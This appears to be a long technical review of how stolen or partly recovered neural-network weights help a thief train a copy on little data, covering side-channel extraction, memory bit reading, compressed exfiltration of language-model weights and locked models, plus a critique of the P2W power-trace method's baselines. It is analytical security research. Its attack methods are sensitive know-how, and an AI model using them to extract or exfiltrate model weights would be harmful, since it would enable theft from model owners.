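# Stolen model weights as a starting point for training on limited data

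## What a thief recovers and why a starting point matters

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns during training. A thief who steals a complete, working set can run the network immediately. Many thefts would yield only rough estimates of the weights, the first few layers, or a file that works only on the owner's chips. The thief can still load this material into a new network and train from there instead of starting from random numbers. How much this helps depends mainly on how much data the thief has, because someone with plenty of examples could train a good network without the stolen weights.

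Data are also a large part of why a trained network is worth stealing. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers on model theft and defences against it, lists the work an owner has already put in: gathering samples, having experts label them, choosing the architecture and training settings, and training the network, which may take many rounds of expensive computing. The literature usually calls the network under attack the target model. The thief's version has many names, including substitute, surrogate, clone and copy.

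### Weights, training and the random start

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, write one layer as f(a) = g(Aa + B), where a is the list of numbers from the previous layer, A is a grid of weights, B is a list of offsets called biases, and g is a fixed non-linear function. The function g is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each row of A, with its bias, belongs to one neuron. The number of layers and their widths make up the architecture, while the values in A and B, all loosely called weights, come from training. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, used as a target a small eight-layer image classifier with about 550,000 weights. ResNet-18, a common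 image network, has about 11 million.

Training needs labelled examples and a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. Gradient descent works out, for each weight, in which direction a small change would lower the loss, and then moves all the weights a small step that way:

new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient over a batch of examples)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The procedure then repeats with the next batch, often many thousands of times. The final weights are therefore the starting weights plus the sum of these small corrections.

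Training normally starts from random weights. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a textbook, explains that if the weights all started at zero, every neuron in a layer would perform exactly the same computation, so a wide layer would behave as if it had a single neuron. Random values make the neurons differ, but they contain no information about the task, so all of that information has to come from the training examples.

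Fine-tuning starts from weights learned in earlier training instead of random ones. This is common for image networks, according to *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* (2021), because few people have the resources to build a dataset the size of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Practitioners instead take a network that someone else trained on a large dataset and continue training it on their own smaller one, adjusting all or some of its layers. A thief who continues training from stolen weights does the same thing without permission, and the stolen weights may be partly wrong.

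### Why few examples are not enough

A network with far more weights than examples can fit the examples perfectly without learning anything useful. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), the classic demonstration, replaced the labels of an image dataset with random ones, and ordinary training still fitted them perfectly. Because the random labels had no connection to the images, the network had to memorise them. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, treats overfitting as a distinct phenomenon. In overfitting, accuracy on the training examples keeps rising while accuracy on unseen inputs stalls or falls.

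A network can have far more capacity than its training data can fill. In *P2W*, Siyadatzadeh, Mehrafrooz and colleagues (2025) trained a network to classify diabetes cases from 45 records. Its hidden layers have 128, 64, 64 and 64 neurons, which implies more than 16,000 weights, not counting those that read the input. The 45 yes-or-no labels hold at most 45 bits of information. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-style language models can store about 3.6 bits per weight, and finds that they memorise until this capacity is full and only then begin to generalise. At that rate, the diabetes network could store roughly 60,000 bits. The rate may not carry over to a small medical classifier, but 45 bits of labels would still leave much of the network undetermined. In the *P2W* experiments, networks that started from random weights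 overfitted the training records, while those that started from estimates of the target's weights kept improving on unseen records too.

When more than one set of weights fits the training examples, the starting point determines which set training reaches. Suppose the right rule is y = 3x₁ + x₂, and the thief has one example, x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, y = 4. Any two weights that add up to 4 fit it. With squared error as the loss, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so their sum moves to 4 while their difference stays the same. From a random start of (0.5, 0.1), it ends at (2.2, 1.8). From a stolen start of (3.3, 1.1), where both weights are wrong, it ends at (3.1, 0.9). Both results fit the example exactly, but for the input (1, 0), where the right answer is 3, the first gives 2.2 and the second gives 3.1.

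Deep networks don't separate as cleanly into what the data determine and what they leave unchanged, but experiments show something similar. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks from different random starts on the same randomly labelled pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training pictures, but on new pictures they grew more confident and disagreed more. With true labels and the full training set, disagreement stayed low on both. Random labels are the extreme case because they carry no information about unseen pictures. A small set of true labels presumably falls between random labels and the full set of true ones, and if so, a good starting point should lose value as the thief's data grow.

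### What the thief knows and holds

Nearly all of this research assumes that the thief knows the architecture. Qaiss and colleagues justify this by noting that architectures are often public or easy to infer. Siyadatzadeh and colleagues add that makers of embedded devices typically take a network design from a public library and keep only their data and training methods private. The assumption seems fair for such devices, but it gives the thief a large advantage, because a list of weights is of little use to someone who doesn't know where each one belongs in the network.

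The amount of data the thief has varies much more, and it is "limited" only relative to the target's own training. The *P2W* experiments use between 22 and 150 records. Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2021), in *DeepSteal*, allow up to 10% of the labelled training data. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, retrain a language model on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is a lot of text but only about 0.01% of what the target was trained on.

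Studies of model theft differ in whether the thief can query the target. Much of the literature lets the thief send inputs and train the copy on the answers. This is a strong advantage because the target labels as much data as the thief can collect. Part of the copy's accuracy then comes from those answers, so its results are not directly comparable with those of a copy that got only weights from the target. Rakin and colleagues give their thief neither outputs nor gradients. The thief in *P2W* cannot look inside the chip or reprogram it, but can measure its power use while it runs. Power use is a side channel, a physical or memory effect of computation that reveals something about the data being processed.

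The recovered weights themselves come in five forms:

- **Approximate values throughout.** Siyadatzadeh and colleagues infer an estimate of every weight from the chip's power use.
- **Some layers.** Qaiss and colleagues keep the early layers, which they recover with high precision, and retrain the others from fresh values.
- **Some bits.** Rakin and colleagues read part of the binary digits of the weights out of a computer's memory, which narrows many weights to a range.
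- **A compressed whole.** Brown and colleagues shrink a language model to as little as a bit or two per weight, so that a thief could smuggle it out of a data centre faster, and repair the damage by further training.
- **A complete but locked set.** Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, describe networks that function correctly only with a secret key held by the device.

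What a thief recovers from locked weights depends on the lock. In the scheme of *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), the key is a small set of influential weights, and the network is unusable without them, so the thief seems to be in much the same position as one who stole only part of the weights. *Deep-Lock* (2020) considers a thief who has the locked weights and the architecture and retrains on a limited dataset until the network performs well despite a wrong key. Oesch and colleagues distinguish an attacker who copies the locked file from one who recovers usable weights and one who keeps querying the device, and they point out that a scheme may stop only the copying.

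### How exact the weights must be

Exact replication, with every weight identical to the target's, is the most demanding aim. Jagielski and colleagues call it a strawman for a thief who sees only inputs and outputs, since many different sets of weights produce the same outputs. Side channels avoid this limit because the measurements depend on the stored weights themselves, but exact replication is still a long way off. Qaiss and colleagues simulated a thief with 150,000 noise-free measurements of their eight-layer classifier, far better conditions than any real thief would have, and the thief still did not recover every weight correctly.

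Matching the target's accuracy took far fewer measurements. In the same simulation, 5,000 were enough to produce a network about as accurate as the target, which gets 84.45% of test pictures right. Small errors tend to disappear as they pass through a network, because ReLU turns all negative numbers into zero and rounding removes slight differences. But two classifiers can both be right 84% of the time and fail on different pictures. A thief who wants to reproduce the target's mistakes, for instance to prepare attacks on it, needs high fidelity, meaning that the copy and the target give the same answer on a large share of inputs.

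The proportion of wrong weights in a stolen set is a poor guide to how much retraining it will need, because one bad row can do more harm than a thousand tiny errors. In a few of the simulated thefts, a group of weights in the last layer came out with reversed signs, and the network consistently misclassified one class. A few labelled examples were enough to find and correct the reversed signs. Rakin and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing a few tens of weights, out of millions, wrecked a network.

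The least demanding aim is a good starting point for training on a related task. The weights will have to change for the new task, so the thief only needs enough of them to compute something useful for it. This is the stated purpose of *P2W*, although its tests give the copy the same classification task as the target.

A thief who has a complete, exact and usable set of the weights can load them and run the target model, with no retraining for the original task. Further training on a handful of examples could as easily harm the model as help it. The weights' value as a starting point matters only when some are damaged or missing, when a lock spoils them, or when the thief wants the network for a different task.

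### Neurons have no fixed order

Judging stolen weights by how close they are to the target's, number by number, can mislead, as a very small network shows. The network has one input x, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output. The first neuron multiplies x by 1, the second multiplies it by −1, and the output adds the two results. The neurons give 5 and 0 for x = 5, and 0 and 5 for x = −5, so the network computes the absolute value of x. Its weights, listed with the incoming ones first, are (1, −1, 1, 1).

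Swapping the two hidden neurons changes the list to (−1, 1, 1, 1) but leaves the output the same for every x. Although both networks are perfect, the average of their lists is (0, 0, 1, 1), which gives a network that outputs zero for every input.

Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the function a network computes. This property is called permutation symmetry. For a hidden layer h = ReLU(Wx + b) followed by z = Vh + c, any reordering P of the neurons turns W into PW, b into Pb and V into VPᵀ, and leaves z unchanged. A layer of n neurons has n! such orderings. ReLU networks also have a rescaling symmetry, because multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU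 Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, proved that reordering and rescaling, alone or combined, are the only transformations within a broad class of smooth maps that preserve the function for every setting of the weights.

They also trained pairs of networks, each network on its own 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, to roughly 44 to 48% accuracy. A plain average of the two sets of weights scored 17.27%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. After they reordered the neurons to match, the average scored 43.57%, and when they also rescaled them, it scored 45.61%. The networks were small, with hidden layers of 32, 64 and 128 channels (the equivalent of neurons in an image network), but their channels can still be ordered in about 10³⁴⁰ ways.

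The order alone is not an obstacle for most thieves, because a side channel ties each recovered value to a position in the target, and a copy with the same architecture has the same positions. But mixing values from differently ordered networks causes problems, so a thief cannot safely fill in missing weights in one stolen network with weights from an independently trained one, even if both were trained for the same task. Statistical estimates have a similar weakness. If a measurement fits two orderings equally well, the guess with the lowest expected squared error is their average, which mixes the two.

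Oesch and colleagues propose a defence in which a device would reorder and rescale its model's neurons at every start-up, so that measurements from different sessions would no longer be of the same stored numbers. They concede that a thief could still take many measurements within one session.

Measuring how useful stolen weights are as a starting point requires training the copy and testing it on inputs it has not seen. Comparing their values with the target's can mislead. A copy could contain all of the target's neurons in a different order, so that almost every weight differs from the one in the same position in the target, and still work perfectly. Another copy's weights could lie halfway between those of two good networks and be nearly useless.

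## How the gain over training from scratch is measured

Every measure of the gain from stolen weights compares the copy with at least one other network. The copy's accuracy on unseen inputs alone wouldn't show how much the weights helped, because training from random weights on the thief's examples would also have produced a network with some accuracy. Researchers express the comparison in several ways, and how large the same result looks can depend on which one they use.

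Most of the careful work comparing training from existing weights with training from scratch comes from research on transfer learning, the lawful reuse of trained weights for a new task. Its measures and controls also apply to stolen weights.

### One result in seven measures

Suppose a stolen network sorts patients into ill and healthy, and the test set holds 500 of each. The target gets 90% of them right. The thief has 100 labelled records. Training on those records gives 60% from random weights and 80% from the stolen weights. From scratch, the thief would need 1,000 records to reach 80%. The scratch network also takes 40 epochs, or passes through the training examples, to reach its 60%, which the copy reaches after 2. If S, C and T are the accuracies of the scratch network, the copy and the target, these invented numbers give:

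| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gain | C − S | 20 points |
| Accuracy ratio | C / S | 1.33 |
| Share of the gap closed | (C − S) / (T − S) | 67% |
| Data saving at 80% accuracy | examples needed from scratch / examples needed from the stolen start | 1,000 / 100 = 10 |
| Fidelity | inputs on which copy and target agree / all test inputs | 82% (scratch network: 62%) |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.80 (scratch network: 0.50) |
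| Epochs to 60% accuracy | passes through the training examples | 2 (scratch network: 40) |

It is correct to say that the copy was a third more accurate, that the weights helped as much as having ten times the data, or that they made training twenty times faster. Someone could play the theft down by reporting the first figure or play it up by reporting either of the others.

F1 combines precision, the share of patients flagged as ill who are ill, with recall, the share of ill patients whom the network flags. The copy finds 400 of the 500 ill patients and wrongly flags 100 healthy ones, so its precision and recall are both 0.8. The scratch network finds only 200 and also wrongly flags 100, so its precision is 0.67 and its recall is 0.4. Siyadatzadeh and colleagues report F1 alongside accuracy because accuracy can mislead when a network does well on only one class.

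Jagielski and colleagues measure fidelity on inputs drawn from a chosen distribution. In the example, the two networks are both right about 760 patients and both wrong about 60. With only two classes, they give the same answer whenever both are wrong, so they agree on 820. A copy that got every patient right would have a fidelity of only 90%, because it wouldn't repeat the target's mistakes. The choice of distribution matters because high fidelity on ordinary inputs doesn't guarantee agreement on slightly altered ones, which a thief needs to craft inputs that fool the target.

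"Epochs to convergence" usually means the number of passes until accuracy stops improving. Two networks can stop improving at very different accuracies, so a count to a fixed score is easier to interpret. Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Transfusion*, a study of medical images, counted training steps to a fixed score. Speed is a poor measure of final accuracy, however. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, saved a network at many stages of training on ImageNet and used each stage as a starting point for new tasks. The gain in speed began to level off at the tenth stage, while final accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving until about the sixtieth.

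Published results diverge as much as the invented ones. In *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, Wu, Li and Liang (2022) compared several starting points for T5-Small, a language model with 60 million weights. They calculated the share of the gap each one closed, using a model first trained on ordinary text in place of the target. One starting point was a model first trained on LIME, a set of artificial exercises in substituting symbols. On translating Java code into C#, LIME raised the percentage of exactly right outputs from 57.0% to 59.0%. Training on ordinary text first raised it to only 61.6%, so LIME's two-point gain closed 43% of the gap. On turning questions into formal queries, LIME gained 47 points and closed 86% of the gap. The second gain is more than twenty times the first in points but only twice as large as a share of the gap.

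The scoring rule can have a similar effect. On MTOP, a test of turning spoken-style commands into a formal language, the LIME start nearly doubled the share of exactly right answers, from 38.6% to 73.7%. The same networks' F1 score, which gives credit for partly right answers, rose from 83.0% to 94.0%.

Data saving is probably the measure a thief would care about most, but it takes the most computation to measure, because the experimenter has to train networks from scratch on many different amounts of data. In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained an image network on strings of nested brackets before showing it any pictures. This raised its later ImageNet accuracy from 77.5% to 79.2%. Alternatively, the network could match the original accuracy with 28% fewer showings of pictures, a data saving of about 1.4. That figure refers to about 385 million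 showings of a little over a million different pictures, so a thief who is short of different examples might save much less, or more.

### What else could explain the gain

The baseline trained from scratch shows how well the thief could do with only their own data. It and the network that starts from stolen weights need the same architecture, training examples and tuning effort, though their best settings may differ. Matsoukas, Fredin Haslum and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, searched for the best learning rate separately for each kind of starting point. The best rate for random weights was three times the best rate for trained weights, so tuning only the network with trained weights and reusing its rate would have handicapped the baseline.

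Testing the stolen weights before the thief trains them shows how much of the gain comes from the weights alone and how much from training on the thief's data. If they score 70% in the patient example, half of the 20-point gain existed before the thief used a single record. If they score 85%, the training made the model worse.

Chance level is the score of a network that has learned nothing. For the patients it is 50%, so the scratch network is 10 points above chance and the copy is 30 points above. Chance level has to be calculated separately for each measure. A network that classifies everyone as ill has an F1 of 0.67, which is higher than the scratch network's 0.50. A baseline below chance suggests a problem with the baseline. Siyadatzadeh and colleagues' scratch networks average 31% and 43% on two balanced two-class tasks, and their headline gain of "up to 3 times" is a ratio to the 31%.

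Including a simple classifier in the comparison guards against a poor choice of model to train from scratch. Logistic regression, for instance, has only one weight per input feature plus an offset, so it may do well on 45 records that a network with thousands of weights overfits. If it is as accurate as the stolen copy, the thief could have reached that accuracy without stealing anything.

Stolen weights may also help only because they come from a trained network, in which case another trained network might help as much. Training a public pre-trained model on the same examples tests for this. In *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*, Zhang, Fang and Shi (2021) trained copies of an image classifier on its answers to 10,000 queries, without any stolen weights. A copy that started from public ImageNet weights reached 78.1% accuracy, almost matching the target's 78.4%, while one with the same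 architecture and random starting weights reached 20.1%. If an experiment compares a stolen start only with a random one, the measured gain could therefore be one that free public weights would also provide. The target had apparently started from ImageNet weights too, which would make the public weights an unusually good match.

If the thief wants a model for the same task, the ceiling is the target's own accuracy. For a different task, a better ceiling is the accuracy of a complete, exact copy of the target after further training on the thief's examples. Neither ceiling is a strict limit. If the thief's examples resemble the test set more closely than the owner's did, the thief's model could be more accurate than the target, and the share of the gap closed would then exceed 100%.

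### Reused features or well-scaled weights

Trained weights differ from random ones in two ways. They form features, which are combinations of weights that respond to something useful, such as an edge in a picture. They also have a different typical size in each layer, which matters even without the features because signals that grow or shrink too much from layer to layer slow training. A thief can reproduce these sizes fairly well from two numbers per layer, the average and the spread of the weights.

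Shuffling the weights within each layer separates the benefit of the learned features from the benefit of well-scaled weights. In a small example from Wu and colleagues, shuffling a grid that holds the weights −1, 2, 2 and 5 puts the same four numbers in random places. Resampling, a similar control, draws four new numbers from a bell curve with the same average, 2, and the same standard deviation, about 2.4. Both keep the layer's statistics and destroy its features. Unlike reordering whole neurons, shuffling breaks up each neuron's set of weights. If a model trained from shuffled weights does as well as one trained from intact weights, the stolen weights helped only by providing a sensible scale.

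Raghu and colleagues made this control well known in 2019. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network with about 24 million weights, to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Their score, called AUC, is the probability that the network ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one, so guessing gives 50%. With 10,000 photographs, the network scored 93.3% starting from random weights, 94.8% from ImageNet weights and 94.4% from resampled ones, so two numbers per layer were enough for most of the gain. Shuffled weights sped up training about as much as resampled ones. These results cast doubt on the common assumption that transfer learning works by reusing features, although Raghu and colleagues did find signs of reuse in the lowest layers.

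A year later, Neyshabur and colleagues shuffled the new task's pictures instead of the weights. They cut each picture into blocks, some as small as a single pixel, and rearranged them to disrupt the patterns that features learned from ordinary photographs detect. On photographs and clip art, the accuracy advantage of ImageNet weights shrank as the blocks got smaller. On quick sketches, which look little like photographs, it did not shrink this way. Training from ImageNet weights stayed fast on scrambled pictures, while training from scratch slowed sharply. They concluded that features matter a great deal for final accuracy and that something simpler explains much of the speed.

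Matsoukas and colleagues then compared random, resampled and intact weights on five medical datasets and four architectures, with five runs of each. Features mattered in nearly all cases, and most when the dataset was small, when its images resembled ImageNet's, and when the network was a transformer, a design with few built-in assumptions about images. They considered the 2019 finding an isolated case that arises with large datasets unlike ImageNet.

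That explanation doesn't fully account for the result with 10,000 photographs, which is not a large dataset. Matsoukas and colleagues used the same architecture on a still smaller set of retinal photographs and found that resampled weights gave almost none of the gain. The two studies used different scores and datasets, but tuning may also help explain why their results differ. Raghu and colleagues used fixed standard settings throughout. If those settings suited random weights badly, better-scaled weights would have partly compensated for them and so looked more valuable than they were.

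Later experiments with transformers gave a similar range of results. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained very small transformers on artificial sequences, shuffled the weights within each layer, and then trained them on new tasks, mostly with ten random seeds. Shuffling removed nearly all of the gain on a look-up task, in which the network must find the value paired with a given marker in a list of 30 pairs. Most of the gain on sorting numbers remained. The table gives the scores and the share of the intact weights' gain that remained after shuffling, which preserves only the layer statistics.

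| Experiment | Random | Statistics only | Intact | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues: retina, ResNet-50, 10,000 photographs (AUC, %) | 93.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 73% |
| Matsoukas and colleagues: retina, ResNet-50, 3,662 photographs (agreement score, 1 = perfect) | 0.845 | 0.848 | 0.888 | 7% |
| Matsoukas and colleagues: same photographs, transformer | 0.684 | 0.721 | 0.894 | 18% |
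| Shinnick and colleagues: small photographs in 100 classes, transformer (%) | 68.5 | 69.5 | 72.0 | 29% |
| Shinnick and colleagues: look-up task (%) | 11.3 | 17.2 | 98.9 | 7% |
| Shinnick and colleagues: sorting (%) | 82.7 | 94.2 | 98.7 | 72% |

Weight statistics can also matter a good deal in language models. Wu and colleagues found that resampled weights closed 39% of the gap to ordinary text training on average, while the best intact artificial start closed 67%. Lowering only the initial value of the scaling parameters in front of the attention layers closed 21%. However, *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that shuffling removed most of the benefit in its language models, averaged over ten seeds.

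The answer evidently depends on the task and the network, so an experiment with stolen weights needs its own shuffled control. The gain probably comes from the learned features when the thief has little data and wants the model for its original task, since the features were learned for that task. But damaged weights can also be a worse starting point than random ones. When Shinnick and colleagues added heavy random noise to the weights of their sorting network instead of shuffling them, the network scored 37.9% after training, less than half of what it reached from random weights.

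### Weak baselines, small samples and easy tasks

Training the scratch network poorly inflates every comparison with it. If better tuning lifts the scratch network in the example from 60% to 70%, the gain halves to 10 points and the share of the gap closed falls from 67% to 50%, although the copy hasn't changed. The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps, can matter this much. Zhang and colleagues found that Adam, a very common optimiser, always produced significantly worse copies than plain gradient descent on batches. Their copies also kept improving on test data long after overfitting would be expected, so stopping early would have made them worse.

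The measured gain also depends on the architecture used as the baseline. With 5,000 retinal photographs, Raghu and colleagues' ResNet-50 scored 92.2% from random weights and 94.6% from ImageNet weights, a gain of 2.4 points. A simpler network about a third of the size reached 93.6% from random weights, which reduces the gain to one point. Comparing identical architectures is the right way to isolate the effect of the weights, but whether they are worth stealing should be judged against the best network available without them.

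When the training set is small, the measured gain depends partly on which records happen to be drawn. Siyadatzadeh and colleagues' smallest training set has 22 records, so one unusual patient makes up almost 5% of the data. If accuracy varies between random draws with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between one network started from stolen weights and one trained from scratch, each on its own draw, has a standard deviation of 10 × √2, or about 14 points. Stolen weights that improve accuracy by 10 points would then look harmful about a quarter of the time. Averaging over k draws divides the standard deviation by √k, so 20 draws reduce it to about 3 points. Training both networks on the same draws usually reduces it further, because an unlucky draw lowers the accuracy of both.

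Results can vary widely with the random starting weights even when training data is plentiful. In Shinnick and colleagues' test of adding numbers written backwards, the training examples were practically unlimited, but models trained from random weights averaged 76.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 23 points across ten seeds. Models that started from trained weights averaged 90.1%. The difference of 13.7 points has a standard error of about 7.6, which is too large to rule out chance with much confidence. Repeating the training from one stolen set of weights also doesn't measure how much the results of the theft vary, since a second attempt might recover better or worse weights. A full test would repeat the theft, ideally on several targets.

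On an easy task, a useful starting point can produce almost no gain in the final score. With all of their roughly 250,000 retinal photographs, Raghu and colleagues got 96.4% from random weights and 96.7% from ImageNet weights, although the ImageNet weights made training faster. The share of the gap closed doesn't help in such cases because the gap it divides by is tiny. If the scratch network gets 96%, the copy 97% and the target 98%, the copy has closed half of the gap, but a chance difference of half a point in the copy's score would change that to a quarter or three quarters. The usual remedy is a harder task or a smaller training set. Wu and colleagues tested summarisation with 10,000 training examples instead of the full set of about 290,000 because the smaller set makes the effect of the starting point easier to see.

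## Approximate weights inferred from a power trace

Siyadatzadeh and colleagues designed P2W ("power traces to weights matrix") for someone who has too few examples to train a good network and wants to build on an existing one that runs inside an embedded chip. A second neural network estimates every weight from one measurement of the chip's power use, and a copy of the existing network starts its training from those estimates. With 22 to 150 training examples, copies that started this way averaged 92% accuracy over three medical tasks, while networks that started from random weights averaged 37%.

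If these figures hold, one rough measurement is nearly as useful as the target's exact weights. This conclusion is open to doubt because the baseline did worse than guessing on two of the three tasks, and Siyadatzadeh and colleagues did not test whether a measurement of an unrelated network would have worked equally well. They also changed the method substantially between the first version (February 2025) and the conference paper (March 2026). In the 2025 version, the copies averaged 97%.

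### How P2W turns a trace into weights

A chip's power use depends on the numbers it processes, because switching a binary digit takes energy. Siyadatzadeh and colleagues model the power that a chip draws while it multiplies a weight w by an input x as

P = κ · HW(wx) + noise

where κ is a constant and HW, the Hamming weight, is the number of ones in the binary form of the product. A trace is the series of power readings over one complete run of the network. It therefore contains a faint mark of every multiplication, in the order in which the chip performs them.

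To learn what these marks look like, the thief needs a clone device, a programmable chip of the same type as the target's. The thief loads it with surrogate models, which are networks that have the target's architecture but whose weights the thief knows. Every surrogate processes the same randomly chosen input, so the traces differ only because of the weights and the noise. Principal component analysis reduces each trace, which may contain millions of readings, to 1,024 numbers. Each number is a weighted sum of the readings, and together they preserve as much of the variation between traces as possible.

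Each shortened trace is paired with the weights that produced it. The 2026 version uses 2,000 pairs for a smaller network and 2,900 for a larger one (2,800 in the 2025 version). Three quarters of the pairs are used to train an encoder-decoder network, which takes a trace's 1,024 numbers and outputs a matrix with one row per neuron. Each row holds the neuron's weights and bias, and shorter rows are padded with zeros. Training minimises the mean squared error, the average of (estimated weight − true weight)² over the matrix.

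The thief then records a single trace from the target, using the same input as before, and the decoder converts it into a matrix of estimates. (The paper's introduction mentions several traces with different inputs, but the method and experiments use one.) The copy has the target's architecture, so the thief can load every estimate into it and continue training on the small dataset.

### What the copies scored

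Both networks consist only of fully connected layers. The smaller one has hidden layers of 128, 64, 64 and 64 neurons and a single output. The larger one has hidden layers of 128, 128, 64 and 64 neurons and three outputs. The weight counts in the table include biases and assume one input per listed feature. The accuracies for training from scratch are averages over 20 random draws of the training set.

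| Task | Classes | Training records | Features | Weights | Accuracy from guessing | Scratch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG (brain recordings) | 2 | 22 | 19 | 19,201 | 50% | 31% |
| Diabetes | 2 | 45 | 9 | 17,921 | 50% | 43% |
| Sleep | 3 | 150 | 13 | 30,915 | 33% | 40% |

Siyadatzadeh and colleagues show the copies' accuracy on each task only in a bar chart, but the averages limit the possible values. If three tasks average 92%, none can be below 76%. The claim that accuracy rose "up to three times" is consistent with a score of about 93% on EEG. They describe the copies as slightly less accurate than the targets. Since no target can exceed 100%, the copies closed at least 87% of the average gap between the scratch networks and the targets.

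Before any further training, the estimated weights did noticeably worse. Siyadatzadeh and colleagues write that these estimates carried over "more than 60%" of the target's knowledge, but they don't define the measure. If they divided the copy's accuracy by the target's, the figure is less impressive than it sounds, because random guessing would score 53% on a two-class task where the target is 95% accurate.

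Most of the copies' final accuracy above chance may then have come from training on a few dozen records, even though the same records helped the scratch networks very little. This could happen if a copy's hidden layers compute useful features but its last layer combines them wrongly. Such a copy would score badly at first, and a few labelled examples could correct it, as they corrected the reversed signs in Qaiss and colleagues' simulated thefts. Retraining only the last layer of the P2W copies would show whether the same thing happened here.

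### A baseline that does worse than guessing

The scratch networks' 31% on EEG is harder to explain than a score near 50%, because reversing every answer would have made them right 69% of the time. Overfitting doesn't explain it, since a network that has memorised its training records without learning anything general should be right about half the time on new ones. Bad luck also seems unlikely. If the networks had only guessed, and their individual scores had varied by 10 points, the average of 20 independent runs would usually have been within 5 points of 50%. The runs shared a test set, so they were not fully independent, but a shortfall of 19 points is large. Reversed labels in the small training sets would explain the scratch scores, but they would also have harmed the P2W copies, which improved when they trained on records from the same source.

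Whatever the cause, these baselines make the gain look larger than it is. Replacing the two scores below 50% with 50% raises the average baseline to 47%. The copies' gain then falls from 55 points to 45, and they are twice as accurate as the baseline instead of two and a half times. The threefold gain on EEG falls to less than twofold. The share of the gap closed hardly changes, and would still be at least 85%, because a higher baseline also shrinks the gap.

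The comparison also lacks a simple classifier such as logistic regression, which would need only ten weights for the diabetes records and would better show what the thief could achieve with those records alone.

The weak baseline also affects a test in the 2025 version that the 2026 version leaves out. Siyadatzadeh and colleagues made one class twice as common as the others in the training sets. The accuracy of the scratch networks fell by up to 32% and their F1 by up to 72%, while the copies lost at most 5% and 7%. They concluded that P2W copes well with unbalanced data. The copies' small losses are encouraging, but the contrast with the scratch networks adds little, because a fall of 32% from the scores in the table leaves between 21% and 29%, depending on the task, which is below chance for all three.

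### Could the surrogates' own weights have done the job?

A decoder that learns from examples of weights can produce plausible weights without paying much attention to the trace. In the 2025 version this was a serious possibility, because the surrogates were trained networks. Siyadatzadeh and colleagues trained the smaller one on heartbeat recordings and heart disease records, and the larger one on blood pressure data. Their algorithm divides these datasets into chunks, trains the surrogate on one chunk, records a trace, and carries on training the same surrogate. It never returns to random weights. (With the ten chunks of blood pressure data and 30 repetitions, the algorithm as printed could yield at most 1,650 pairs, well short of the 2,800 that they report, so the actual procedure must have differed somewhat.)

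Training surrogates from one another in this way keeps their neurons in the same order, so the neuron in row 5 of one surrogate is a slightly changed version of the neuron in row 5 of the previous one. This makes decoding easier, but it also means that the average of all the surrogates is probably a working network, whereas the average of independently trained networks would be close to useless.

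The distinction matters because a decoder trained on squared error estimates a weight as its mean over the surrogates when the trace gives no information about it. A decoder that ignored the trace would output the average surrogate every time, and in the 2025 version this could have been a reasonable starting point for training.

Research on networks that generate weights suggests that the concern is realistic. In *Generative Modeling of Weights*, Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025) examined four methods that learn from collections of trained networks to produce new ones. Nearly everything the methods produced was a copy or a blend of networks in the collection. One method, p-diff, learns from 300 snapshots of a single network, saved at consecutive steps of one training run, which resemble P2W's chain of surrogates. Its output clustered around the average of the snapshots, and averaging 16 random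 snapshots produced networks with about the same accuracy and pattern of mistakes as p-diff's. None of the four methods used a power trace, so the result doesn't carry over directly to P2W, but it does show that accurate output is poor evidence that a generator has learned anything beyond its examples.

The 2026 version addresses much of this objection. Its surrogates are untrained networks with random weights, so they contain nothing useful to copy. A random network classifies at about chance level, and the average of thousands of them has weights near zero. Siyadatzadeh and colleagues also added a comparison with networks trained on the old surrogates' datasets. They tested the heartbeat network on EEG, the heart disease network on diabetes and the blood pressure network on sleep. All three scored lower than copies that used P2W's estimates without further training, and they still scored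 lower after training on the thief's small datasets. Before that training, the blood pressure network did much worse on sleep than the networks trained from scratch.

This comparison counts against the idea that the 2025 decoder merely reproduced its surrogates, since the surrogates were trained on the same three datasets. But it is a weak test of whether some other trained network would serve the thief just as well, because the records in each pair of datasets differ in length: 188 bytes for heartbeat and 19 for EEG, 16 for heart disease and 9 for diabetes, and 50 for blood pressure and 13 for sleep. Siyadatzadeh and colleagues don't explain how they fed the short records into networks built for longer ones. Even if they filled the gap with zeros, a weight trained on one measurement would now be applied to a completely different one. This is very different from ordinary transfer learning,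 where both tasks take the same kind of input.

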